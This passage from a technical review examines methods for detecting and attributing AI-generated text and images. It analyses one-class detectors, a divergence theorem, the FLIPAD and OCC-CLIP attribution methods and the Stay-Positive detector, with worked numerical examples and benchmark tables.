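Zeng and colleagues set m_in to −27 but give m_out as −2 in one place and −5 in another. If m_out is −5 and there are three generators, a machine text with logits 28, 3 and 2 has an energy of about −28 and incurs no penalty. A human text with logits 10, 2 and 1 has an energy of about −10, which is below m_out, so it incurs a penalty of 25 before weighting by λ.

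All three versions add the same contrastive loss. For a text q, a set Z⁺ of texts that should be similar to it and a set Z⁻ of texts that should not, the loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺) / ( exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(S(q, z)/τ) ) ]

where S is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, s⁺ is the average of S(q, z)/τ over Z⁺, and the sum runs over Z⁻. The total loss gives the one-class or energy part and the contrastive part equal weight.

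The full method is therefore not strictly one-class. Zeng and colleagues describe the contrastive part as supervised discrimination between human and machine text, which requires examples of both. The energy penalty also uses human examples. HRN's own loss does not, but the HRN and energy versions start from the weights of DeTeCtive, an earlier detector trained on both classes.

A detector can train on human examples and still treat generated text as the in-distribution class, but here those examples bring back the problem this framing was supposed to avoid. If the human training texts are unrepresentative, the contrastive loss can fit their peculiarities, just as a two-class detector would. Cosine similarity also lets the human texts cluster, because vectors that training pushes as far as possible from one direction all end up near the opposite direction.

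### What the theorem proves

Zeng and colleagues support their diagnosis of two-class detectors with a result that they call Theorem 2. It compares a training set with the real world. In both, they assume, a given text has the same probability of being human-written, but the training set contains some kinds of text too rarely. They measure the mismatch in human text with the Pearson chi-squared divergence

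D = ∫ P_real(x)² / P_train(x) dx − 1

where P_real and P_train are the densities of human text in the real world and in the training set. D is zero when the two are identical, and grows without limit as the training set neglects something common.

The theorem is about excess loss, the amount by which a classifier's average cross-entropy exceeds the lowest achievable value. For any small number Δ, there is a classifier whose excess loss is below Δ on the training distribution but above

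0.9 · q · (D + 1) · Δ

in the real world, where q is the share of texts that are human-written.

Suppose the collectors of a training set favour certain websites that hold 10% of the world's human text, and sample the remaining 90% at only 1% of its true rate. For the proportions to sum to one, they must over-sample the favoured part by a factor of 9.91, since 9.91 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 1. Then

D = 0.1/9.91 + 0.9/0.01 − 1 ≈ 89

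With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the multiplier is 0.9 × 0.5 × 90, or about 40. An excess loss of 0.01 in training can hide one of at least 0.4 in use. (This follows the proof. The statement of the theorem has the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give a divergence of about 9 and a multiplier of about 4.)

To prove it, Zeng and colleagues construct a classifier whose errors are concentrated where the training set has the least data. In the example, its excess loss is about 0.1Δ on favoured human texts and 100Δ on neglected ones. Suppose also that an ideal classifier would give every human text a probability of 1 of being human. If Δ = 0.01, the constructed classifier has an excess loss of 1 on each neglected text. It gives that text a probability of only e⁻¹, or 37%, of being human, and so labels it machine-written. It therefore mislabels 0.9% of the human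 texts in training and 90% of those in the real world.

With Δ = 0.005, the probability becomes e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, and the classifier labels every text correctly. The multiplier is the same in both cases. The theorem bounds the loss, and a large relative increase in loss may not change any labels. It therefore does not support Zeng and colleagues' inference that error rates can be many times higher in use than in training, although they can be.

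The theorem has more serious gaps as an argument for one-class detection. It proves that a bad classifier exists, but not that training would find it. A perfect classifier fits the same training data even better. In a training set with 100,000 human texts, about 900 would come from the neglected 90%, and a network might learn a good deal from them. Only experiments can show which kind of classifier training produces.

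The theorem also gives no bound for one-class detectors. A network trained only on machine text may still map a human text to the centre of its sphere, since its training does not penalize this.

Finally, the theorem doesn't establish the asymmetry between human and machine writing. It assumes that each text is as likely to be human in the training set as in the real world. If the training set contains only 1% as many human texts of some kind as it should, it must also contain only 1% as many machine texts of that kind, because otherwise those odds would change. When both classes have some chance of producing every text, the favoured websites' kind of writing must account for 10% of machine text too, and the divergence for machine text is also 89. The distribution of machine text can stay the same while that of human text shifts only where the classes don't overlap, and there the theorem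 allows the asymmetry without explaining it. Swapping "human" and "machine" throughout gives an equally valid proof that two-class detectors can fail on new generators.

Zeng and colleagues concede in an appendix that the assumption usually fails, and their reason is more persuasive than the theorem. Humans might produce a certain style ten times as often as machines do. If the training set has all of the machine examples it should but only 1% of the human ones, machine examples of that style will outnumber human ones by ten to one. A classifier that learns the training data perfectly will then label the style machine-written with 91% confidence. Better training can't fix this, because the mistake is in the data. They also prove a version of this, showing that for some slightly defective datasets, every classifier that fits the data optimally has a real-world loss that grows with the divergence.

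A detector that treats machine-written text as the in-distribution class will also attribute human writing in a given style to a machine if machines produce that style often enough for it to fall inside the detector's boundary. The framing helps only with human writing that is unlike both the human and the machine texts in the training set.

Two-class text detectors fail in roughly this way. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa as a plain two-class detector on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues call DeepFake, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this for each domain. The detector labelled most of the human texts from unfamiliar domains as machine-written, often with near certainty. Adding training data from other benchmarks didn't solve the problem.

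### Results on text

The main experiments compare the three versions with a two-class classification head. M4, the third benchmark, covers nine languages.

| Training | DeepFake AUROC | DeepFake FPR95 | M4 AUROC | RAID AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class head | 89.0% | 75.8% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Deep SVDD version | 98.3% | 8.9% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| HRN version | 97.0% | 4.4% | 96.4% | 88.1% |
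| Energy version | 97.6% | 12.3% | 96.2% | 93.6% |

Zeng and colleagues take a high FPR95 to mean that machine text often passes for human, so human text appears to be the positive class. If so, the Deep SVDD version misses about 9% of machine texts on DeepFake when it correctly accepts 95% of human ones.

The nine-point gap on DeepFake is less impressive than it looks because other two-class detectors have scored well above 89.0%. Shen and colleagues trained every weight of RoBERTa-large with an ordinary two-class loss and got 98.2% on the benchmark's standard split, in which the training and test sets cover the same mix of domains and generators. Longformer, a two-class detector that reads longer passages, had reached 99.0%. RoBERTa-large is bigger than the encoder Zeng and colleagues used, but size doesn't reliably help on this benchmark. In their comparison of encoders, the Deep SVDD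 version did worse with the large BERT model (93.1%) than with the small one (96.9%). Their headline figure of 98.3% comes from the best of the nine encoders they tried.

In an ablation on DeepFake, the AUROC is 88.6% with the contrastive loss alone and 93.7% with Deep SVDD alone. The Deep SVDD version is strictly one-class and does well without any human text in training, but it trails a good two-class detector by more than four points. It catches up only when the contrastive loss is added, which requires human examples. On familiar kinds of text, these experiments give no reason to prefer treating generated text as the in-distribution class over careful two-class training.

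Treating machine-written text as the in-distribution class is supposed to help most on unfamiliar text. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the DeepFake dataset, once with domains absent from training and once with language models absent from training. They compared their method with DeTeCtive, which labels a text by looking up its nearest neighbours in a database.

| Detector | Unseen domain: AUROC | FPR95 | Unseen model: AUROC | FPR95 |
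|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 76.5% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 70.8% |
| Deep SVDD version | 97.9% | 10.2% | 93.4% | 25.8% |
| HRN version | 98.0% | 12.0% | 95.2% | 30.9% |
| Energy version | 96.0% | 8.3% | 90.2% | 38.1% |

The Deep SVDD version loses almost no performance on unseen domains, but on unseen models its AUROC falls by about five points and its FPR95 nearly triples. This pattern is expected under the generated-ID framing, which guards against unfamiliar human writing but not against new generators. The unseen-domain result is the best evidence for the framing, because the two-class detector of Shen and colleagues did badly on unseen domains. But Zeng and colleagues don't report how their own two-class head performs there. DeTeCtive differs from their detector in several ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from modelling only one class.

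The comparisons with other detectors are also questionable. Binoculars is a detector that needs no training and compares the predictions of two language models. Zeng and colleagues list its AUROC on DeepFake as 61.7% in their table but 88.1% in their discussion of the table.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a RAID-trained version on more recent language models. It reached 93.2% on outputs from GPT-4, ChatGPT and a Llama 2 chat model, all of which RAID includes. On news summaries from GPT-4o, which RAID doesn't include, it reached 100%, with an FPR95 of zero. It would be odd if an unseen generator were easier to detect than those in the training data. A plausible explanation for the perfect score is that the human and machine texts in that small test differ in some simple way, such as length or format, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

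### Exchanging the two classes

Zeng and colleagues tested the choice of class by training Deep SVDD on DeepFake twice without the contrastive loss, changing only which class went inside the sphere.

| Class inside the sphere | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text (human text is OOD) | 93.8% | 33.7% |
| Human text (machine text is OOD) | 69.6% | 79.1% |

The 24-point gap is large, and a weak baseline can't explain it, because both detectors use the same method and benchmark. For a strict one-class text detector, machine-written text is clearly the better class to model.

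The gap could arise even with unlimited human data, so it doesn't prove that human writing is too diverse to sample. Suppose a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for machine text, and with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 for human text. Suppose both distributions are known exactly, so more human samples wouldn't help. Distance from the machine mean then separates the classes with an AUROC of about 87%. Distance from the human mean gives only about 66%, because most machine texts fall well within the human range.

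The reversed experiment is therefore good evidence that machine text is the more compact class, but weaker evidence that human text can't be sampled. In the same example, a two-class detector that knew both distributions would do at least as well as either one-class detector, because ranking texts by the ratio of the two densities gives the highest possible AUROC. A one-class detector can beat a two-class detector trained on samples only when the available human samples are unrepresentative.

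### From text to images

The methods transfer to images without changes. Deep SVDD, HRN, the energy score and the contrastive loss all operate on vectors, which an image encoder can supply as well as RoBERTa can. Theorem 2 is about densities on an arbitrary space, so it applies to photographs as it does to essays, and it leaves the same questions open. The argument about under-sampled styles also applies. If a training set contains too few photographs compressed by a messaging app, and generated images with similar traces are common in it, a perfectly trained two-class detector will flag such photographs as generated.

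Researchers have measured the compactness of machine text, but they still need to repeat the measurement on images. The language models in these experiments all produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GANs and diffusion models produce images in quite different ways, and Ojha and colleagues found repeating frequency patterns in the output of some GANs that were missing from diffusion images. A fair measurement would use an encoder that was not trained to separate the classes, as Quaremba and colleagues did. The reversed experiment is also easy to repeat, by training Deep SVDD once on generated images and once on photographs. To show a benefit over two-class detection, the method would have to outperform a well-trained two-class detector with the same encoder and examples, on both unfamiliar photographs and images from unseen generators.

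Two-class text detectors tend to label unfamiliar human writing as machine-written, and treating machine text as the in-distribution class is meant to prevent this. Most of the image detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, labeling generated images as real.

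## Recognising the images of a single generator

Single-model attribution is the task of determining whether a particular generator made a given image. It is the narrowest form of the generated-ID framing. The in-distribution class contains only that generator's images, so photographs and images from other generators are out-of-distribution. It is probably also the easiest form, because all the in-distribution images come from one network with one set of weights.

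In *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion*, Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to treat this task as anomaly detection. They consider a company that suspects someone of using its generator without permission. The company can't collect images from every other generator, since new ones keep appearing, but it knows its own generator in full detail.

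### Working back through the last layer

Their method, FLIPAD (final-layer inversion plus anomaly detection), asks what would have had to happen inside the generator for it to produce the image. In the last layer of a typical generator, a linear map G turns a large array of hidden values z into one number per pixel and colour. An activation function σ, such as tanh, then squeezes those numbers into the range of pixel values:

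x = σ(Gz)

FLIPAD first undoes the activation, which gives o = σ⁻¹(x). It then looks for hidden values z that satisfy Gz = o.

A tiny example from Laszkiewicz and colleagues shows why this can be informative. The last layer takes four hidden values, a and b above c and d, and produces an image of 3×3 pixels. It does so by placing a copy of a small grid of weights (0 and 1 above 2 and 3) at each of four overlapping positions, multiplying each copy by one hidden value, and adding up the overlaps. The pixels are then:

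| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | a | b |
| **Middle** | 2a | 3a + 2b + c | 3b + d |
| **Bottom** | 2c | 3c + 2d | 3d |

In the image with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 4, 6) and (4, 12, 9), the top row gives a = 0 and b = 1, and the bottom corners give c = 2 and d = 3. The centre pixel must then be 3a + 2b + c = 4, and it is. If someone changes the centre pixel to 4.01, no hidden values can produce the image, so this layer didn't make it. A detector that uses only pixel values would have trouble with such a change, because the change can be arbitrarily small.

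Actual generators rarely allow such a clean verdict. One of the networks in the experiments has 262,144 hidden values behind 12,288 output values, so there are usually infinitely many solutions for any image, including a photograph. But some solutions are more ordinary than others. Laszkiewicz and colleagues therefore compute the average hidden values z̄ over many generated images and look for a solution close to that average:

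minimise ‖Gz − o‖² + λ‖z − z̄‖₁

The first term makes z reproduce the image. The second adds up the absolute differences from the average, which tends to leave many hidden values exactly at their average. λ sets the balance between the two terms. This is a lasso problem, a standard form of regression with an absolute-value penalty. It is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also prove that the solution is unique with probability 1 if the layer is a convolution whose weights come from a continuous distribution. Inverting the whole generator has neither guarantee and takes much longer, about 300 minutes for 1,000 small face images compared with 17 for the last layer alone.

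The recovered hidden values then go to an anomaly detector, DeepSAD, which extends Deep SVDD to use labelled outliers. Leaving out weight decay and a constant factor, its objective here is the average over the training images of

(‖φ(zⱼ) − c‖²)^yⱼ

where φ is the detector's own network and c is the fixed centre. The exponent yⱼ is +1 for images from the generator and −1 for outsiders. For the generator's own images, this is the Deep SVDD cost. For an outsider the cost is inverted, so a squared distance of 4 costs 0.25 and a squared distance of 0.1 costs 10. The known outsiders are usually the real images that the company used to train its generator. The threshold needs no outsiders, since FLIPAD sets it to accept 99.5% of a held-out sample of the generator's own images.

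FLIPAD requires the generator's weights, a supply of its images and, normally, its real training images. The generator's final activation must also be invertible. Skip connections, which feed earlier layers directly into the output, make the inversion harder, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues didn't apply FLIPAD to StyleGAN2.

### Results by generator

The main experiments used four small GANs that produce images of 64×64 pixels. Laszkiewicz and colleagues trained one set of GANs on celebrity faces and another on bedrooms. They trained each detector on 10,000 images from its own GAN and 10,000 real images, then tested whether it could distinguish its GAN's images from real ones and from those of each of the other three GANs. Two simpler detectors, RawPAD and DCTPAD, applied DeepSAD to raw pixels and spatial frequencies respectively. The table shows average accuracy over the four comparisons,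 where guessing would get 50%.

| Known generator | RawPAD: faces | DCTPAD: faces | FLIPAD: faces | RawPAD: bedrooms | DCTPAD: bedrooms | FLIPAD: bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 95.0% | 81.3% | 99.3% | 67.1% | 80.5% | 97.8% |
| WGAN-GP | 59.1% | 65.0% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 68.1% | 97.7% |
| LSGAN | 99.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 67.9% | 98.2% |
| EBGAN | 99.5% | 92.1% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 99.4% |

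FLIPAD is the only one of the three that works for every generator. The averages hide a pattern in DCTPAD's errors, though, which shows up when the opponents are separated. These are the results with WGAN-GP's faces as the known class:

| Detector | Real images | DCGAN | LSGAN | EBGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawPAD | 65.5% | 60.2% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| DCTPAD | 99.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 49.7% |
| FLIPAD | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

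The DCTPAD detector for WGAN-GP rejected nearly every photograph but accepted practically every image from DCGAN and EBGAN. DCGAN and WGAN-GP have the same generator architecture, and EBGAN's is similar, whereas LSGAN enlarges its images in a different way. Shared architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the EBGAN detector rejected almost all of WGAN-GP's faces, but a second experiment supports it as part of the explanation. Laszkiewicz and colleagues retrained each GAN from different random starting weights and tested whether the detectors could distinguish the original's images from those of the retrained copies. DCTPAD's accuracy was between 50% and 55%, so the frequency traces seem to come from the architecture and training procedure, not the particular weights. FLIPAD, which uses those weights, was at least 89% accurate in every case except LSGAN's faces, where its accuracy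 was 70%.

FLIPAD's advantage shrank or disappeared under harder conditions. JPEG compression at quality 80 cut its average accuracy to 81% on faces and 68% on bedrooms, below RawPAD's 86% and 75%, even though the detectors had trained on compressed images. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tried to distinguish version 2-1 of Stable Diffusion, a popular diffusion model, from other versions, using images from version 1-4 as the known outsiders. FLIPAD's accuracy was 91–93%, and RawPAD's was 89–93% without using the model's weights. A simpler method averages the noise patterns in the generator's images into a fingerprint and checks how well a new image correlates with it. Its accuracy was 93.8% against each version, without training on any outsiders, but its average accuracy on the small GANs varied widely, from 50% to 96%.

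### A few images and no access to the model

Outsiders who want to check an image from a commercial generator have neither its weights nor its training data, and sampling thousands of images can be expensive. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model Generated This Image?*, assume only a few dozen examples. Their method, OCC-CLIP, keeps CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and learns two text prompts, one for "target" and one for "non-target". Each prompt consists of 16 adjustable vectors followed by the class name. If s_T and s_N are the similarities between an image's vector and the vectors of the two prompts, then

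P(target | x) = exp(s_T) / (exp(s_T) + exp(s_N))

By default, the target class contains 50 images from the source model. The non-target class has to represent all other images, and Liu and colleagues fill it with random photographs, by default from COCO.

They call this one-class classification because the only generated examples come from the target generator. But the formula compares two classes, and its log odds are s_T − s_N. If similarity is a dot product, the boundary between the classes is flat in CLIP's space and does not enclose the target images.

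Fifty photographs are a thin sample of everything else, so Liu and colleagues stretch it with adversarial augmentation. At each training step, they calculate how to change every pixel of a non-target image to increase the classifier's error, and move each pixel a small amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The altered photograph looks more like a target image to the classifier but keeps its non-target label. This pushes the boundary closer to the target images, leaving less room for images from other generators on the target side.

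With Stable Diffusion as the target and seven other generators as opponents, augmentation raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955. Liu and colleagues got the best results by altering between half and three-quarters of the photographs. Altering all of them gave 0.917, which is lower than the score without augmentation. Altering only target images gave 0.824, because that widens the target class instead. Ordinary augmentations such as blurring, rotation and added noise also lowered the average, to between 0.80 and 0.86.

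The average AUROC varied with the target generator, from 0.868 for a latent diffusion model to 0.985 for StyleGAN2. The latent diffusion model was hardest to tell from GALIP, a GAN, with an AUROC of 0.653. For Stable Diffusion against the closely related DeepFloyd, the AUROC was 0.765. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was much easier to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.975 using ten example images and 0.996 using fifty.

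OCC-CLIP performs poorly on a newer set of generators. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested it in November 2026 with the original recipe on seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. Its average AUROC on unprocessed images was 0.668. It scored lowest, 0.529, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version of the model used in the main 2024 experiment. Doubling the number of training images and adding processed copies raised the average only to 0.707. One possible reason for the low scores is that the newer generators resemble each other more in the features CLIP records. Wang and colleagues also gave every generator the same prompts, so the detector couldn't rely on differences in subject matter.

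### How much outsiders help

FLIPAD and OCC-CLIP both train on real images as examples of everything that didn't come from the target generator. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) found that even a small sample of outliers can be useful for images, although in theory it shouldn't help much, because outliers can differ from the known class in endless ways. They took one kind of object from ImageNet as the known class and 29 others as the outliers to detect, and drew training outliers from kinds of object that weren't in the test. An ordinary two-class classifier needed only 64 random outliers to beat the best earlier anomaly detector, which had an average AUROC of 85.7%. With the full outlier collection, the classifier reached 97.7%, slightly above DeepSAD's 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD without outliers got 64.8%, DeepSAD 94.5%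 and the two-class classifier 96.1%.

Ruff and colleagues suspected that a photograph is so informative as an outlier because it contains structure at many scales, from overall shapes to fine texture, and so supplies many examples of what the known class is not. To test this, they blurred the 64 training outliers to remove fine detail. Performance fell quickly even with slight blurring. With enough blurring, a detector that draws a closed sphere around the known class outperformed the plain classifier. The sphere detector also did better with the smallest outlier sets, and on handwritten digits, which have little fine texture.

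These results weaken the case for a closed boundary, since a plain classifier trained with a few outliers did as well or better on ordinary photographs. They may not carry over fully to attribution, because the outliers in Ruff and colleagues' tests show different objects, whereas two generators given the same prompt may produce images of the same object that differ only in faint traces.

Wang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly by running one attribution method with and without outsiders. The method, SpCon, passes an image twice through the target generator's autoencoder, which translates between pixels and a compressed representation. It then compares the changes made by the two passes for each colour and band of spatial frequencies, which gives 48 numbers. SpCon fits a probability density to these numbers using 100 images from the target, each in a clean version and six processed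 ones. Without outsiders, a new image's score is the log of that density. With outsiders, SpCon fits a second density to them and subtracts its log from the score.

The table shows averages over the seven generators. Each target was tested against the other six generators and COCO photographs. The last column gives the share of the target's processed images that SpCon detected at a fixed threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. Setting that threshold required labelled images from outside the target class, even in the first row.

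| Outsiders used for fitting | AUROC: clean | AUROC: processed | AUROC: social media | Caught, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.876 | 0.858 | 18% |
| ImageNet photographs and images from Kandinsky 3, a generator not in the test | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.937 | 46% |
| All the opponents in the test | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 69% |

On clean images, outsiders barely change the AUROC, but they increase the share of the target's images caught at the fixed threshold. SpCon caught 70% without outsiders, 96% with outsiders that were not in the test, and nearly 100% when the outsiders were the opponents themselves. On processed images, outsiders that were not in the test more than doubled the share caught. This fits the argument from the text experiments that a ratio of two densities ranks items better than either density alone if the samples are good enough.

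Some outsiders help more than others. In a smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues, SpCon without outsiders had an AUROC of 0.869 on images with familiar kinds of processing. Adding only ImageNet photographs raised it to 0.918, although most of the other image sources in the test were generators. Images from Kandinsky 3 raised it to 0.933, but images from another generator, Qwen-Image, left it at 0.869. It would have been hard to predict which of the two generators would help.

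A better score can also make up for a lack of outsiders. *AEDR* (2025) likewise passes an image twice through the target's autoencoder, but scores it by the ratio of two errors, corrected for how uniform the image is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it used no outsiders and beat the version of SpCon that also used none, on clean images (0.997) and on social media (0.903). It did worse on the wider set of processed images (0.810).

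When good examples of non-target images are hard to find, unlabelled images from the web can serve as imperfect substitutes. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) train a linear classifier on CLIP features to separate DALL·E 3 images from all others. Trained on a few known sources, the classifier performed poorly on unfamiliar generators such as Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. They then collected unlabelled web images and trained the classifier to label all of them non-target. Some of those images may come from DALL·E 3, and the classifier could meet this objective by labelling everything non-target, so they require the average loss on the labelled images to stay below twice its original value. They report that the web images substantially improved attribution against unseen generators. The approach relies on the target's images being a small part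 of the web sample, so it would presumably work less well for a generator whose images are very common online.

Strict one-class attribution can also succeed when the setting is narrow enough. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) is designed for an auditor who has approved one version of a generator and wants to know whether the provider has secretly replaced it. The auditor secretly picks 32 colour values at random positions and trains a network to predict them, using only images from the approved version. The network must compress the whole image before predicting, so it learns to rely on regularities in how that version's pixels relate to one another. Larger errors on a new image suggest a different source. The auditor also sets the error threshold using only the approved version's images.

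Yao and Juarez tested this on six versions of StyleGAN2 that differ only in the number of training photographs and how the developers augmented them. The mean AUROC was 99.3%. At a threshold meant to accept 95% of the target version's images, the detector wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other versions. Training used only the target version's images, so a detector can recognise one generator very precisely without examples from others. But every image was a face of the same size, and Yao and Juarez say the method is suited to a known set of generators, not to attributing every image on the internet.

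### From one generator to all of them

These successes don't show that generated images as a whole form a compact class, because several compact groups can be far apart. Suppose a feature has mean −10 for one generator and 10 for another, both with standard deviation 1, while real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. An interval of ±2 around either generator's mean contains 95% of its images and only 0.4% of real ones. A single interval that covers both of these intervals runs from −12 to 12 and contains practically every real image.

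A trained network might solve this by finding a better feature, such as the absolute value of the old one. This puts both generators at about 10, so they form one tight group, well away from most photographs. But a third generator with mean 5 stays outside that group. A network can therefore group the images of its training generators tightly without learning anything that applies to a new generator.

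Attribution requires features that distinguish generators, whereas detecting generated images requires features that generators share. FLIPAD's detector for WGAN-GP faces rejected at least 97% of the images from each of the other GANs. That is excellent attribution, but treating every rejected image as real would miss nearly all of those images. DCTPAD, trained on the same faces, failed at attribution but was much better at detection. It accepted nearly all the images from two GANs absent from its training data and about 78% of LSGAN's, while rejecting more than 99% of photographs. Its closed boundary around generated images therefore extended to other generators. With EBGAN as the known class, however, DCTPAD rejected at least 97% of the faces from WGAN-GP and LSGAN, so its success depended on the choice of training generator.

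Recent attribution results suggest that each generator has a distinct signature. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, trained a small network on image patches to identify the source of an image. It was right 98.9% of the time with 25 candidate generators (chance is 4%) and 95.0% of the time with 27 candidates from another benchmark. They altered images in controlled ways and found that the network relies on local, low-level patterns. Its features also grouped related models together, although its training included no information about which models were related.

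Models derived from the same base can be hard to tell apart. *DNA* (2026) describes how one base model gives rise to many variants, which often share an autoencoder and differ in the network that feeds it. Wang and colleagues concede that evidence from the autoencoder alone can't reliably distinguish such variants, so a method like SpCon may recognise a whole family instead of the single model it was meant to recognise. This is a defect for attribution but an advantage for a detector that models generated images, since images from a new member of a known family would fall inside the detector's boundary. It offers no protection against a generator from a new family.

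## A detector that counts only the traces of generation

A detector for a family of generators needs traces that the generators share. Sundara Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, argue that it should use only those traces. On their view, an image is fake if it contains a generator's artifacts and real if it contains none, so no feature of an image should count as evidence that it is real. The generated-ID framing rests on the same reasoning, but they apply it by changing the last layer of an ordinary two-class network rather than by drawing a sphere around generated images.

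They apply the idea mainly to latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. These models run diffusion in a compressed representation, then use an autoencoder's decoder to turn the result into pixels. Because all their images come from a decoder, the images may share traces even if the models differ in other ways.

### Evidence for "fake" and evidence for "real"

Many image networks end in the same way. The network turns an image into a list of features and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer multiplies each feature hᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds a constant b, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability:

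P(generated | x) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ + b)

Because no feature can be negative, a feature with a positive weight can only make the image look more generated, and one with a negative weight can only make it look more real. Sundara Rajan and Lee call the sum of wᵢhᵢ over the positive weights the fake score, and the sum over the negative weights the real score.

Stay-Positive makes the real score zero for every image. Sundara Rajan and Lee first train the whole network normally. They then freeze the features, reset the last layer to zero and retrain it on the same real and generated images, replacing any negative weight with zero after each update. Because the features are frozen, this retraining is logistic regression with nonnegative weights, which is a convex problem like FLIPAD's inversion.

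The retrained detector adds b to an image's fake score and labels the image generated if the total is positive. An image with no fake features has a total of b, so b must be negative for the detector to call it real. This design deliberately makes real the default class, an effect that Ojha and colleagues had found arising unintentionally.

Suppose a network has three features: a grid pattern left by the decoder, unnaturally smooth noise, and crisp small text. Normal training gives them the weights 2, 1 and −3, with b = −1. After retraining the weights are 2, 1 and 0, with b = −2.

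| Image | Grid, noise, text | P(generated) before | P(generated) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the training generator | 2, 1, 0 | 98% | 95% |
| Photograph of a street sign | 0, 0, 1 | 2% | 12% |
| Image from a newer generator | 1, 1, 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Enlarged photograph of a street sign | 1.5, 0, 1 | 27% | 73% |

The newer generator leaves weaker traces, but they still add up to a fake score of 3. Before retraining, the crisp text in the image contributes −3 and cancels the traces, so the detector labels the image real. After retraining, the text contributes 0 and the detector labels the image fake.

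The last row shows a drawback of the method. Enlarging a photograph can leave a regular pattern that resembles a decoder's, and the crisp text had kept this photograph from being misclassified as generated. The method ignores all evidence that an image is real, even when that evidence is correct.

### What the detectors had mistaken for signs of a real photograph

Sundara Rajan and Lee retrained two existing detectors, both built on ResNet-50, a standard image network. Corvi and colleagues trained the first (the "Corvi detector") in 2023 on images from an early latent diffusion model, LDM, and on photographs from COCO and from LSUN, a large collection of scenes and objects. The second (the "aligned detector") comes from *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2025). Its training data includes the same photographs, but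 its fakes are those photographs passed through LDM's autoencoder.

Most of the results are reported as average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged images that are generated, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch progressively more of the generated images. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores roughly the share of generated images in the test set. AP figures from test sets with different proportions of generated images therefore aren't comparable.

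The first false sign of realness was WEBP compression. LSUN's photographs had been compressed with WEBP, a lossy format, and then saved as PNG files, which hides the compression from anyone who checks only the file type. The generated training images had no WEBP artifacts. To test the effect, Sundara Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN and one with COCO alone, then ran both on 500 photographs from Reddit and 500 Stable Diffusion images, compressing only the generated images. As the compression got stronger, the AP of the detector trained with LSUN fell, while the detector trained on COCO alone largely avoided the problem. Retraining the last layer also made both existing detectors much more robust to WEBP, and it didn't require knowing that WEBP was the cause.

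Image size was also a misleading cue for the Corvi detector. Its training procedure cropped images at random and shrank them to 256×256 pixels. Photographs usually started out larger, so the detector learned to associate shrinking with real images. Sundara Rajan and Lee took 500 photographs of faces and 500 Stable Diffusion images, all 1024×1024, and shrank only the generated ones. The retrained detector again performed much better than the original.

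Both of these are accidents of data collection that a careful team might find and fix. The FLUX case is harder to prevent, because the false sign was a real difference between photographs and the generated images of the time. LDM's autoencoder compresses an image into four channels and loses fine detail such as small text, so a detector can reasonably learn that fine detail means a photograph. FLUX's autoencoder has 16 channels and keeps such detail. Sundara Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 COCO photographs through both autoencoders to make two sets of fakes with identical content. The Corvi detector often gave the FLUX versions stronger "real" scores than the LDM versions.

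The FLUX versions also had much lower fake scores. Removing the real score doesn't raise them, so the method can work on FLUX only if the weaker traces still separate its images from photographs.

### Average precision before and after

They are enough, at least for images straight from the generator. Sundara Rajan and Lee collected about 3,000 images from each of nine generators or groups of related generators, and compared each set with the same 6,000 real images, which included photographs, paintings and faces. They had processed half of the real images but none of the generated ones. These are some of the AP figures:

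| Generator | Corvi: original | Corvi: retrained | Aligned: original | Aligned: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.89% | 99.99% |
| Midjourney | 99.46% | 99.79% | 99.90% | 99.93% |
| FLUX | 57.25% | 99.33% | 80.64% | 90.50% |
| Würstchen | 100% | 99.99% | 95.13% | 97.99% |
| aMUSEd | 89.18% | 99.80% | 87.20% | 98.11% |

Retraining barely lowered AP where the original detectors already did well. The largest gain in the table is 42 points, for the Corvi detector on FLUX. AP depends only on how a detector ranks images, so moving the threshold, as Yang and colleagues do, could not have produced this gain. The gain also supports the generated-ID framing, because ignoring the features of photographs improved the detection of images from generators that weren't in the training set.

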